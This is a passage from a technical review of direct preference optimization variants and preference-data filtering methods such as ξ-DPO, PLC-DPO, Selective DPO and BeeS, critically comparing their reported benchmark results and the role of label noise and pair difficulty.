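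These results fit poorly with the argument from first principles. IPO has the best-developed theory but scores below DPO in three of the four columns. Label smoothing makes almost no difference, although UltraFeedback contains wrong labels. The largest gains on AlpacaEval 2, about four to nine points, come from the two methods that deal with response length or off-policy text, and both problems depend heavily on the data. KTO's result is less informative, because its main attraction is that it can use unpaired feedback, and every method here had pairs.

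When the responses come from the model itself, SimPO's advantage narrows. In the Instruct set-up with Llama-3-8B, it leads DPO by 44.7 to 40.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 33.8 to 32.6 on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO beats SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6 to 21.0, but CPO's responses are about 50% longer and the benchmark does not correct for length.

The table has one figure per method, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. A later paper, *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of the uncertainty. It reports 20.3 for ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, while the SimPO paper reports 26.8 with the same benchmark and judge. Most variants differ from DPO by less than this 6.5-point gap.

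### Settings that work as filters: β-DPO and ξ-DPO

Changing the loss and choosing the data overlap. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups the literature into four branches, and its data strategy branch includes methods that alter the loss. IPO and WPO both act as a gradual kind of filter. IPO stops learning from a pair once that pair reaches a target, and WPO gives less weight to pairs that the model would be unlikely to generate.

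β itself has a similar effect. Fan and colleagues quote win rates from the paper that introduced β-DPO, which split its data by how far apart the chosen and rejected responses were in quality:

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Large gap | 7 | 28 | 31 |

A small β works best for pairs with a small gap, and pairs with a large gap need a larger one. Fan and colleagues explain this through the gradient, whose size is β times the weight. A larger β increases the gradient on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, but makes it vanish sooner on pairs that the policy already separates well, which in effect removes them from training.

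β-DPO uses this in two steps. It first sets β afresh for every batch, the small group of pairs behind one update:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha(\bar m - m_0)\big]$$

Here $\bar m$ is the batch's average implicit margin, $m_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets how strongly β responds. A batch with unusually wide margins gets a larger β, which holds the policy closer to the reference. β-DPO then samples pairs within each batch with a probability that falls as their margins move away from $m_0$, so it tends to drop pairs with extreme margins in either direction. This filter is meant to stop a single outlier from distorting β for the whole batch. Because of the filter, β-DPO's results cannot be credited to the loss alone.

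Fan and colleagues found SimPO's γ just as sensitive to the data. In their tests on Pythia-2.8B, a small model, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on small-gap data from 3.2% to 49.5% and left it close to 31% on large-gap data. Their own method, ξ-DPO, replaces both β and γ with one setting. It starts from the average log-probability per token of each response, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$, and divides their difference by the size of their sum:

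$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \Big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\xi - \rho\big)\Big]^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\ell_c - \ell_r}{|\ell_c + \ell_r|}$$

The ratio ρ lies between −1 and 1. For example, if the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, it is 0.2. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size, so a pair whose ratio already exceeds ξ has almost no influence.

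Developers can choose ξ before training by computing ρ for every pair under the starting model. Fan and colleagues take the 95th percentile of these values when a strong reward model ranked the responses, since such data contain many close pairs, and the 99.9th percentile when a weaker one did. Without the near-cutoff from LeakyReLU, the loss pulls well-separated pairs back towards ξ, much as IPO does with its own target. In one set-up, removing it lowered the length-controlled win rate from 57.5 to 21.7, below the starting model's 24.0.

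ξ-DPO beat SimPO by about two to three points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of the paper's set-ups. The same results contain a larger effect that has nothing to do with the loss. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two datasets whose main difference was the reward model that ranked the responses. With the stronger ranker, ordinary DPO rose from 40.2 to 51.9. With the weaker one, replacing DPO with ξ-DPO raised the score only from 40.2 to 47.1.

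### Correcting labels during training: PLC-DPO

cDPO and rDPO apply one error rate to every pair. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, instead judge each pair separately, using the policy in training as the evidence. They treat every label as being in one of three hidden states. It may be clean, in which case training should follow it; flipped, in which case training should reverse it; or tied, meaning that neither response is clearly better.

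For each pair, PLC-DPO takes the implicit margin, subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their running standard deviation. The result, $z$, determines how much weight each state receives:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

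The π terms are fixed starting weights for the three states, and the τ terms set how sharply the final weights respond to the evidence. The loss uses each pair's final weights to mix the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and a term that is smallest when the margin is zero. If the starting weights are equal and both τ terms are 1, a pair with $z = -2$ gets about 96% of its weight on the flipped state, so training mostly reverses its label.

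Two safeguards limit the damage from bad guesses. Training begins with plain DPO because early margins carry little information. The corrected loss then replaces DPO only to the extent that one state clearly dominates.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other noise-tolerant methods across 57 combinations of training data, starting model and benchmark. A reward model judged each method against a DPO model trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, and rDPO came next with 55.5%. The paper cites the R-DPO paper for its rDPO baseline, so it isn't certain which of the two methods was run. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller sample of 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the win rates against DPO were practically equal, at 56.75% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO.

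The size of the gain depends on the training data. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO averaged 60.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, a set of dialogues with improved chosen responses. On two comparatively clean datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, the two methods were about level, with PLC-DPO winning 50.6% and 50.2%. When the researchers swapped 30% of Nectar's labels, PLC-DPO's win rate over a DPO model trained on the same corrupted data rose to 72.3% on a set of three benchmarks. This pattern is expected of a method that corrects labels, and it suggests that a developer with good data has little to gain from PLC-DPO.

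Most of the benefit comes from reversing labels. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 59.0% on four benchmarks. Removing the flipped state lowered the average to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%. Starting with the corrected loss at full strength, without the two safeguards, lowered it to 48.9%, below DPO's average.

A high weight on the flipped state is weaker evidence of a wrong label than the state's name suggests, because $z$ measures a pair's margin against the recent average. Late in training, when the average margin may be well above zero, a pair can have a positive margin and still a negative $z$. The policy has then learned the label, but more slowly than for most pairs, and PLC-DPO may start to train it the other way. In a test with 20% of labels swapped, the average weight on the flipped state was 0.47 for the swapped pairs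 and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen swapped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unswapped pair about 73% of the time. In the remaining 27% or so, the correctly labelled pair has the higher weight, perhaps only because it is hard to learn.

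## Removing the pairs a model finds too difficult

PLC-DPO reverses the label of a pair that the policy is slow to learn. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao and colleagues discard such pairs instead. They argue that a pair too difficult for a model does harm even when its label is right, whereas developers who clean preference data usually look for errors and assume that the remaining pairs can only help. Difficulty depends on the model, so a pair that hurts a small model may be useful to a larger one.

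The pairs that Gao and colleagues would remove are largely the ones to which DPO gives the most weight.

### Learned step and validation loss

A pair's learned step is the training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. At that margin, the policy's implied preference for the chosen response is about 60%. Gao and colleagues compute learned steps only for pairs held out of training, so the result cannot depend on when the model trained on that pair.

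One study followed 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each run used a different sample of the training data. The models learned the pairs at training steps ranging from 1 to 948, in much the same order from run to run.

Finding a learned step means testing the model after every update, which is too slow for a dataset of 60,000 pairs. Validation loss is faster to compute. Developers train a model with DPO on half of the data, then compute its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. For each of the four models, the average learned step and the average validation loss correlated at 0.92 to 0.93. The two measures are far from independent, because both depend on the implicit margin of a held-out pair. A pair whose margin is slow to pass 0.4 will usually still have a small margin at the end of training, and so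 a high loss.

Selective DPO, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, uses validation loss as a filter:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a scoring model on each, starting from the SFT model.
2. Use each scoring model to compute the loss on every pair in the half it has not trained on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six scoring models and three losses per pair.
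4. Rank the pairs by average loss and keep the lowest 50%.
5. Train the SFT model on those pairs with ordinary DPO, from the easiest to the hardest.

The method needs less data in the final run but more computation overall, because the six runs before it, each on half the data, amount to three passes over the whole dataset.

A scoring model can rank a held-out pair correctly only by applying what it learned from other pairs. A high validation loss therefore means that the pair's label doesn't follow from the rest of the data, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the difference between the two responses is subtle.

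### Training with and without the difficult pairs

Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. Throughout training, they used the reward model ArmoRM to compare each model's responses to AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. When the models trained on the pairs in order from easiest to hardest, the win rate rose at first, then fell once they reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate across the four models by 9.4%.

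The gain could have come from sorting the pairs rather than from removing the difficult ones, so the researchers also trained models on the easy pairs in random order. These models did about as well as those trained on sorted easy pairs, which suggests that most of the gain came from removing the difficult pairs.

They ran three more controls, all with Mistral-7B on the Argilla data. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, in case those labels were wrong. They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch of the sorted data, in case the model was forgetting the easy material once the hard material began. They also tried higher and lower learning rates. None of these changes prevented the decline.

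### Could the difficult pairs be mislabelled?

The flipping test does not support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that label noise is not the main cause of the harm, because flipping every label in a block corrects the wrong ones but makes the right ones wrong. If 30% of the hardest pairs had wrong labels, flipping all the labels would raise the error rate in that block to 70%. Flipping reduces errors only if more than half of the labels are wrong, so it could fail to help even if a large minority were wrong.

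Some pairs also have no correct ranking. If both responses are bad, the prompt makes no sense, or the two responses are nearly tied, either label teaches the model something arbitrary. The model would struggle to reverse its ranking of such pairs however common they were, and removing them would still help.

A more targeted test by Gao and colleagues supports their claim better. On UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1 to 15.4 for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.1 for Llama-3-8B. If wrong labels were the main problem and ArmoRM could find them, the gains should have been larger. But flipping labels keeps every near-tie in the training data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often gave both UltraFeedback responses the same score, and that human agreement in the dataset was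 only 59–68%. Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with the paper's own reward model improved both Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks.

The strongest evidence of bad labels is in an appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper, which shows three of the hardest pairs for Mistral-7B in the Argilla data, the same model and dataset as in the flipping test. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested travel description. In another, the user asks whether a sentence follows from a text and offers three options. The rejected response is "Yes.", while the chosen one discusses the World Cup without picking an option. Gao and colleagues call both pairs incorrectly labelled, and say the most difficult pairs in general are likely to be mislabelled, conceptually complex, or unlike the rest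 of the data.

The three easiest pairs help explain why these difficult pairs scored so badly. In all three, the rejected response is written in giggling baby talk. A scoring model presumably learns from such pairs that this style is usually rejected, so it assigns a high loss to a pair in which a similar response is preferred.

The examples printed from around the 60% point of the ranking, where performance starts to decline, fit the capacity theory much better. They include a sum with a 15-digit number, a question about logical inference and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, all with correct labels. Three examples at each point are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that a cut at 50% or 60% removes both hard but valid pairs near the cut-off and mislabelled pairs at the far end. The decline was also steeper on UltraFeedback than on the Argilla data, which Gao and colleagues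 connect with known labelling errors in UltraFeedback.

### Evidence for a limit set by capacity

If capacity is the problem, larger models should tolerate more of the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this on the Argilla data with Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. They sorted the pairs by difficulty, ran each model ten times, and fitted a parabola to the win rates to find the share of the data at which performance peaked. That share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model.

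Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce this trend, so it supports the capacity hypothesis. But each model used a ranking from scoring models of its own size, which could also explain the trend. Larger scoring models may be better at placing bad pairs at the end of the ranking, so a smaller cut would remove them, whatever the trained model can learn. Gao and colleagues also trained a 7B model in an order set by 3B scoring models. It did slightly worse than with the ranking from 7B scoring models, which fits both explanations. Training all three sizes on one shared ranking would help to distinguish them.

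In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) built their pairs from five of the policy's own responses to each prompt, much as in the SimPO paper's Instruct set-up. They used neither UltraFeedback's original responses nor GPT-4's labels. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses, with a low average meaning a hard prompt. Then they trained each model either on the hardest quarter of prompts or on an equal number drawn from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column averages three runs.

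| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT only) | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The hard prompts helped every model, but they helped the two weaker ones less than easier prompts did. For the strongest model, the difference almost disappeared. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its greater capacity. But the Tülu model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are built on the same 8-billion-parameter network, so "capacity" here must mean something other than size that later training can change.

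For the Tülu model, keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.4 to 38.9 and the Arena-Hard score from 38.8 to 40.1. Keeping a random 30% gave lower scores than using the full dataset on both measures. As in Selective DPO, the best share of data to keep has to be found by trial, and Xiao and colleagues suggest tuning it on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval.

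They also checked whether hard prompts help less because the chosen responses to them are poor. They picked the chosen response from 20 attempts instead of five, or took it from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Neither change improved on ordinary training, which is some evidence against the idea that difficult pairs fail because both responses are bad. The evidence isn't decisive, because 20 attempts may not include a good response if the model can't write one, and text from a larger model is off-policy.

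The measure of difficulty may be unreliable, because reward models learn only by comparing responses to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable across prompts. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by checking 800 prompts, on which their difficulty levels agreed with GPT-4o's more than 85% of the time.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues rule out label errors by treating one reward model as an oracle whose preferences are correct by definition. They call a pair easy when the oracle's rewards for the two responses differ widely. Easier pairs still gave better results than harder ones, particularly for smaller base models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. This is probably the cleanest evidence that difficulty matters independently of label errors, although a small reward gap is not the same as a high validation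 loss.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, roughly how much a training step on that pair would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They found that a pair can help one model and harm another, which supports Gao and colleagues' theory. They also found that pairs with medium influence worked best, which weakens another part of the theory. Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the loss on test pairs. Training on the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, which they interpret as overfitting.

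Influence tends to increase with the implicit margin, so a filter that keeps pairs with medium influence discards some of the easiest pairs along with the hardest. Zhang and colleagues built such a filter, which kept 64% of UltraFeedback for Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model beat its SFT version in 87.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval prompts, against 78.4% for a model trained on all the pairs. A model trained only on the discarded pairs still won 61.2%, so those pairs still had some value. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, go further and select the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which they consider the most informative.

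### Easy-to-hard ordering

Selective DPO also sorts the pairs it keeps by difficulty. This practice, called curriculum learning, is much older than DPO and has a mixed record in preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested CurriDPO, an earlier curriculum method, using GPT-4's scores to measure difficulty. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way beat its SFT version 75.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% after ordinary DPO on the full data. Xiao and colleagues sorted prompts from easy to hard and got a length-controlled win rate of 33.8%, compared with 34.4% for random order.

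In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit from ordering pairs from easy to hard. They sorted UltraFeedback by the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two responses, and Llama-3-8B did better on AlpacaEval 2 than with random order. However, their cosine learning-rate schedule makes updates smaller towards the end of training, so the hard pairs change the model less. The sorting may therefore work partly as a mild filter on hard pairs.

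Part of the disagreement may arise because the papers define "difficulty" differently. CurriDPO and Pang et al. sort by how far apart two responses are, whereas Xiao et al. sort by how well the model can handle the prompt. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats these as separate dimensions, while validation loss combines them in one number.

### Selective DPO's scores

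Gao and colleagues report the following results for models trained on UltraFeedback. "Raw" and "LC" are the ordinary and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, LC | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, LC | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
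| SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 16.6 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 23.7 | 24.4 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO beats every variant in the comparison while using half the pairs and an unchanged loss. Its raw win rate is 16.4 points above ordinary DPO's for Mistral-7B and 9.8 points above it for Llama-3-8B. These figures are the basis for the paper's headline claim of a 9–16% improvement. But Gao and colleagues took the DPO results from the SimPO paper, so differences in training code or settings may account for some of the gap.

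The lead over the best variant is much smaller. On Arena-Hard it is 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B, too little to distinguish from sampling error. The leads are larger on AlpacaEval 2, but Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off using earlier training runs that ArmoRM had judged on the same 805 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 is therefore not an independent test of that cut-off, although the use of a different model as the final judge limits the problem.

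Response length explains part of the gain. Selective DPO is the only method in the table whose raw win rate is higher than its length-controlled win rate, as one would expect if its responses had become longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, it beat SimPO and WPO on raw win rate but was only comparable to them on length-controlled win rate.

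Pang and colleagues later reran Selective DPO with the validation losses that Gao and colleagues released, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell shows the AlpacaEval 2 win rate for ordinary DPO, then for Selective DPO.

| Starting model and data | Raw, DPO → Selective DPO | LC, DPO → Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8 → 30.4 | 9.4 → 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7 → 5.5 | 5.1 → 3.9 |
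| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6 → 5.6 | 2.4 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 12.2 → 5.2 | 2.9 → 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's own responses | 20.3 → 1.1 | 19.5 → 3.3 |

On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, Selective DPO again has a much higher raw win rate than DPO, but its length-controlled win rate is no better. Their Arena-Hard scores are also nearly the same, at 20.4 for DPO and 20.5 for Selective DPO. (For Mistral-7B, another table in the paper gives Selective DPO's raw win rate as 3.7, which would put it below DPO.) The result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is so low that the training run probably failed, so we can learn little about filtering from it.

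The rerun has its own bias, since Pang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which trains on the narrow-gap pairs with SFT instead of discarding them. Still, they had no obvious reason to make Selective DPO look good on one measure and not on the other. The raw gain on Llama-3-8B therefore seems real, though much of it seems to come from longer responses.

Gao and colleagues also tested their models outside chat. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. They say the score fell because the filter removes many of the mathematical pairs and because the model often states the right answer in a conversational form that the automatic scorer rejects. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The drop to 14.5% may be peculiar to one training run, because the Mistral model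 that Pang and colleagues trained with Selective DPO scored 28.5%, against 30.5% for DPO. But Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO on GSM8K for all four of Gao and colleagues' models.

The Selective DPO paper also suggests that the method reduces hallucinations, because the trained model gives its own responses a higher probability. But a model can be confident in a wrong answer, and the paper's other results give the claim little support. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Selective DPO scored one to two points below ordinary DPO for Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and about three points above it for Qwen-2.5-7B.

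## Keeping the pairs with a wide margin that several scorers agree on

In Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest validation loss, which are the pairs with the widest implicit margins under their scoring models. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the problems with the other pairs to the model's limited capacity, whereas Deng and colleagues attribute them to noisy labels. Deng and colleagues also don't trust the implicit margin on its own, so they combine it with the external margin, which is the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives the two responses.

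### How noise shrinks the learned reward

Suppose an annotator's choice depends on the true difference in reward plus a random error that averages to zero. The effects of these errors don't cancel out over many pairs, because the logistic curve flattens as the margin grows. An error that narrows a wide margin therefore lowers the probability of the right choice by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it.

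For example, at a true margin of 2, an annotator without errors would prefer the better response 88% of the time. If errors add 2 to the margin or subtract 2 from it with equal chance, that probability becomes 98% or 50%, which averages 74%. A model trained on such choices learns a margin of about 1.05, roughly half the true one. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. Their argument applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the errors are small compared with the margin and unrelated to the content of the responses. In the extreme case, the errors are so large relative to the reward that every choice is random, and the best estimate of every weight is zero.

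Choosing pairs with wide margins counteracts this, partly because fewer of their labels are wrong. With the same errors of ±2, annotators choose the worse response 26% of the time at a true margin of 2, but only 6% of the time at a true margin of 4. Another reason is that an observed margin includes the error. The pairs with the widest observed margins tend to be those whose margins the error increased, so the model learns a larger reward difference than the true one. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and use it to offset the shrinkage, but their method doesn't ensure that the two effects balance. If every pair in the subset points the same way, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they consider regularisation or early stopping indispensable.

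### Whether a smaller β would do the same

Shrinkage alone is a weak reason to discard data. If noise multiplies every learned reward by the same factor $c$, the best policy becomes:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{c\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/c)}$$

Noise-free labels would give this same policy with a larger β. If $c$ is 0.5, training at β = 0.1 is equivalent to noise-free training at β = 0.2. A developer could therefore keep all the data and get the noise-free policy for β = 0.1 by setting β to 0.05.

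The same reasoning helps explain why, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising β did not protect models from noisy labels and in some summarisation tests made the models worse. If noise already acts like a larger β, raising β further is the wrong correction.

In a finite dataset, training on a mislabelled pair pushes the policy towards whatever happens to distinguish the worse response from the better one. Filtering can remove that push by deleting the pair, which changing β can't do. Lowering β lets the policy move further on every pair, including the mislabelled one.

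Errors can also follow a pattern, and then they do more than shrink the reward. *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026), a general statistics paper, studies data in which some outcomes are zero for reasons that an ordinary logistic regression ignores. It proves that the regression can give a feature's coefficient the wrong sign if the feature makes the true outcome more likely but increases the chance of a spurious zero even more. DPO's loss is a form of logistic regression, so something similar could happen with preferences. For instance, if annotators tend to reject accurate responses because the facts in them are unfamiliar, the model could learn to penalise accuracy. Changing β wouldn't fix this, because no value of β reverses the sign. A filter could help, but only if its scorers don't share the annotators' bias.

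Deng and colleagues got mixed results when they tested a small β. They lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 selected pairs of its own responses. The result was comparable to training on the full set, which is 20 times as large. With β at 0.01, a pair keeps a noticeable weight until its log-ratio gap is in the hundreds, so each pair can move the policy much further than it could at 0.1.

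On UltraFeedback's original responses, the same β caused failures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct were trained for two epochs (passes over the data) on 6,000 wide-margin pairs. They answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the average log-probability of the chosen responses dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600, so the gap widened by about 3,000 while both became far less likely. A lower learning rate or a single epoch avoided the problem.

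A small β and a wide-margin subset both inflate the reward, so using them together risks inflating it too much. This is consistent with the β-DPO experiments, in which pairs with a large quality gap needed a larger β. It doesn't show whether moderately reducing β on the full dataset would work as well as filtering. Deng and colleagues held β fixed in their main comparisons, at 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 for everything else.

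### Combining two margins that barely correlate

Reward models sometimes make large mistakes. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the SimPO training data in which the reward model scores a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one. The language model's implicit margin for the same pair is −5.5, which favours the correct answer. A filter that used only the reward model's margin would rank this pair among the best in the dataset.

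Deng and colleagues plotted external margins against implicit margins on four datasets and found almost no correlation. However, implicit margins from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other. The researchers conclude that the external and implicit margins should be combined, and that a small model can compute the implicit margin for a larger one.

The weak correlation is a reason for caution, because two scorers that both measured quality well would agree with each other. Either at least one of them must be measuring mostly something else, or each must be measuring a different part of quality. Combining them can still help, since a high score from both is less likely to result from a quirk of one scorer.

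Their method, BeeS, works as follows:

1. Score both responses in every pair with an external reward model, here an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork.
2. Train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and use it to compute an implicit margin for every pair.
3. Convert each margin into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the two numbers, keep the pairs with the highest result, and train the target model on them with ordinary DPO.

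For the third step, BeeS sets a lower bound $L$ of −2 and an upper bound $U$ so high that very few pairs exceed it. Margins outside the bounds move to the nearest bound, and the rest convert linearly:

$$p = \frac{m - L}{U - L}$$

The fourth step treats these numbers as probabilities that the label is right and combines them by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{both}} = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}} + (1-p_{\text{ex}})(1-p_{\text{im}})}$$

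If $U$ is 8 for both scorers, margins of 6 and 5 become 0.8 and 0.7. The formula combines them into 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90, which is higher than either value alone. Margins of 6 and 0 become 0.8 and 0.2, which combine into 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 0.5, so a wide margin from only one scorer is not enough to get a pair into a small subset. A margin of −2 or less from either scorer gives 0, which in practice excludes the pair.

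These numbers are not real probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the label is right. With the bounds above, BeeS assigns it 0.2, and two such margins combine to 0.06. The formula also assumes that the scorers' errors are independent, and a weak correlation between their margins does not show that they are. These problems matter less for ranking pairs, because BeeS only has to rank the best pairs highest.

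How the two margins are combined seems to matter. An earlier version of the paper also tested adding them, which lets a very high score from one scorer make up for a poor one from the other. On summarisation, adding gave a win rate of 63.75%, compared with 83.25% for the formula. On the other two datasets, the win rates for the two methods were within about two points of each other.

Zhang and colleagues also combine two imperfect scores so that the errors offset each other. Both of their scores depend on the model being trained, whereas BeeS uses one small model's margins for every target model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* instead measures how far preferences about separate aspects of a response conflict.

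### Wide, near-zero and negative margins with 2,000 pairs

Deng and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts; HH, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue; and UltraFeedback. A pair's margin is positive when the scorer gives the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one, and negative when it gives the chosen response a lower score. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with reference responses. The UltraFeedback references came from Text-Davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, so the win rates on that dataset are high.

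| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 34.00 | 70.25 | 61.49 |
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
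| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on pairs with near-zero margins gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons. Training on pairs with strongly negative margins left the model worse than no preference training, though on HH with the external margin the difference was only half a point. These results are good evidence that the margins contain information about label quality, at least as GPT-4 judges it.

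Each scorer did poorly on one of the datasets when used alone. On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the widest implicit margins gave a lower win rate than the SFT model's. On HH, training on the pairs with the widest external margins did slightly worse than training on randomly chosen pairs, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the dialogue being unlike the reward model's training data. BeeS, which combines the scorers, came first or close to first on all three datasets, so combining scorers may help mainly by reducing the risk of relying on the wrong one.

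BeeS beats the full dataset by 83.25 to 36.75 on TL;DR but trails it by 90.25 to 92.00 on HH, a difference well within sampling error on 400 test prompts. The same earlier version of the paper gives 87.25 for the formula on HH, with identical figures for the other selection methods, so the HH result also depends somewhat on how the method is set up.

The TL;DR gap looks too large for filtering alone to explain. Training on all 92,858 pairs raised the win rate by less than three points over SFT, and training on 2,000 random pairs raised it more. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won about 61% of comparisons on the same summarisation task, though with a different model and different reference summaries. The full-data run may have gone badly. BeeS still beats the random subset by almost 37 points with the same amount of training.

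The training curves don't fully fit Gao and colleagues' account of difficulty. Loss fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and stayed high only on the near-zero pairs. A model can evidently learn "wrong" preferences easily when trained on nothing else. In a mixed dataset, such pairs may have a high validation loss because they contradict the majority, rather than because they exceed the model's capacity.

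### A tenth of UltraFeedback

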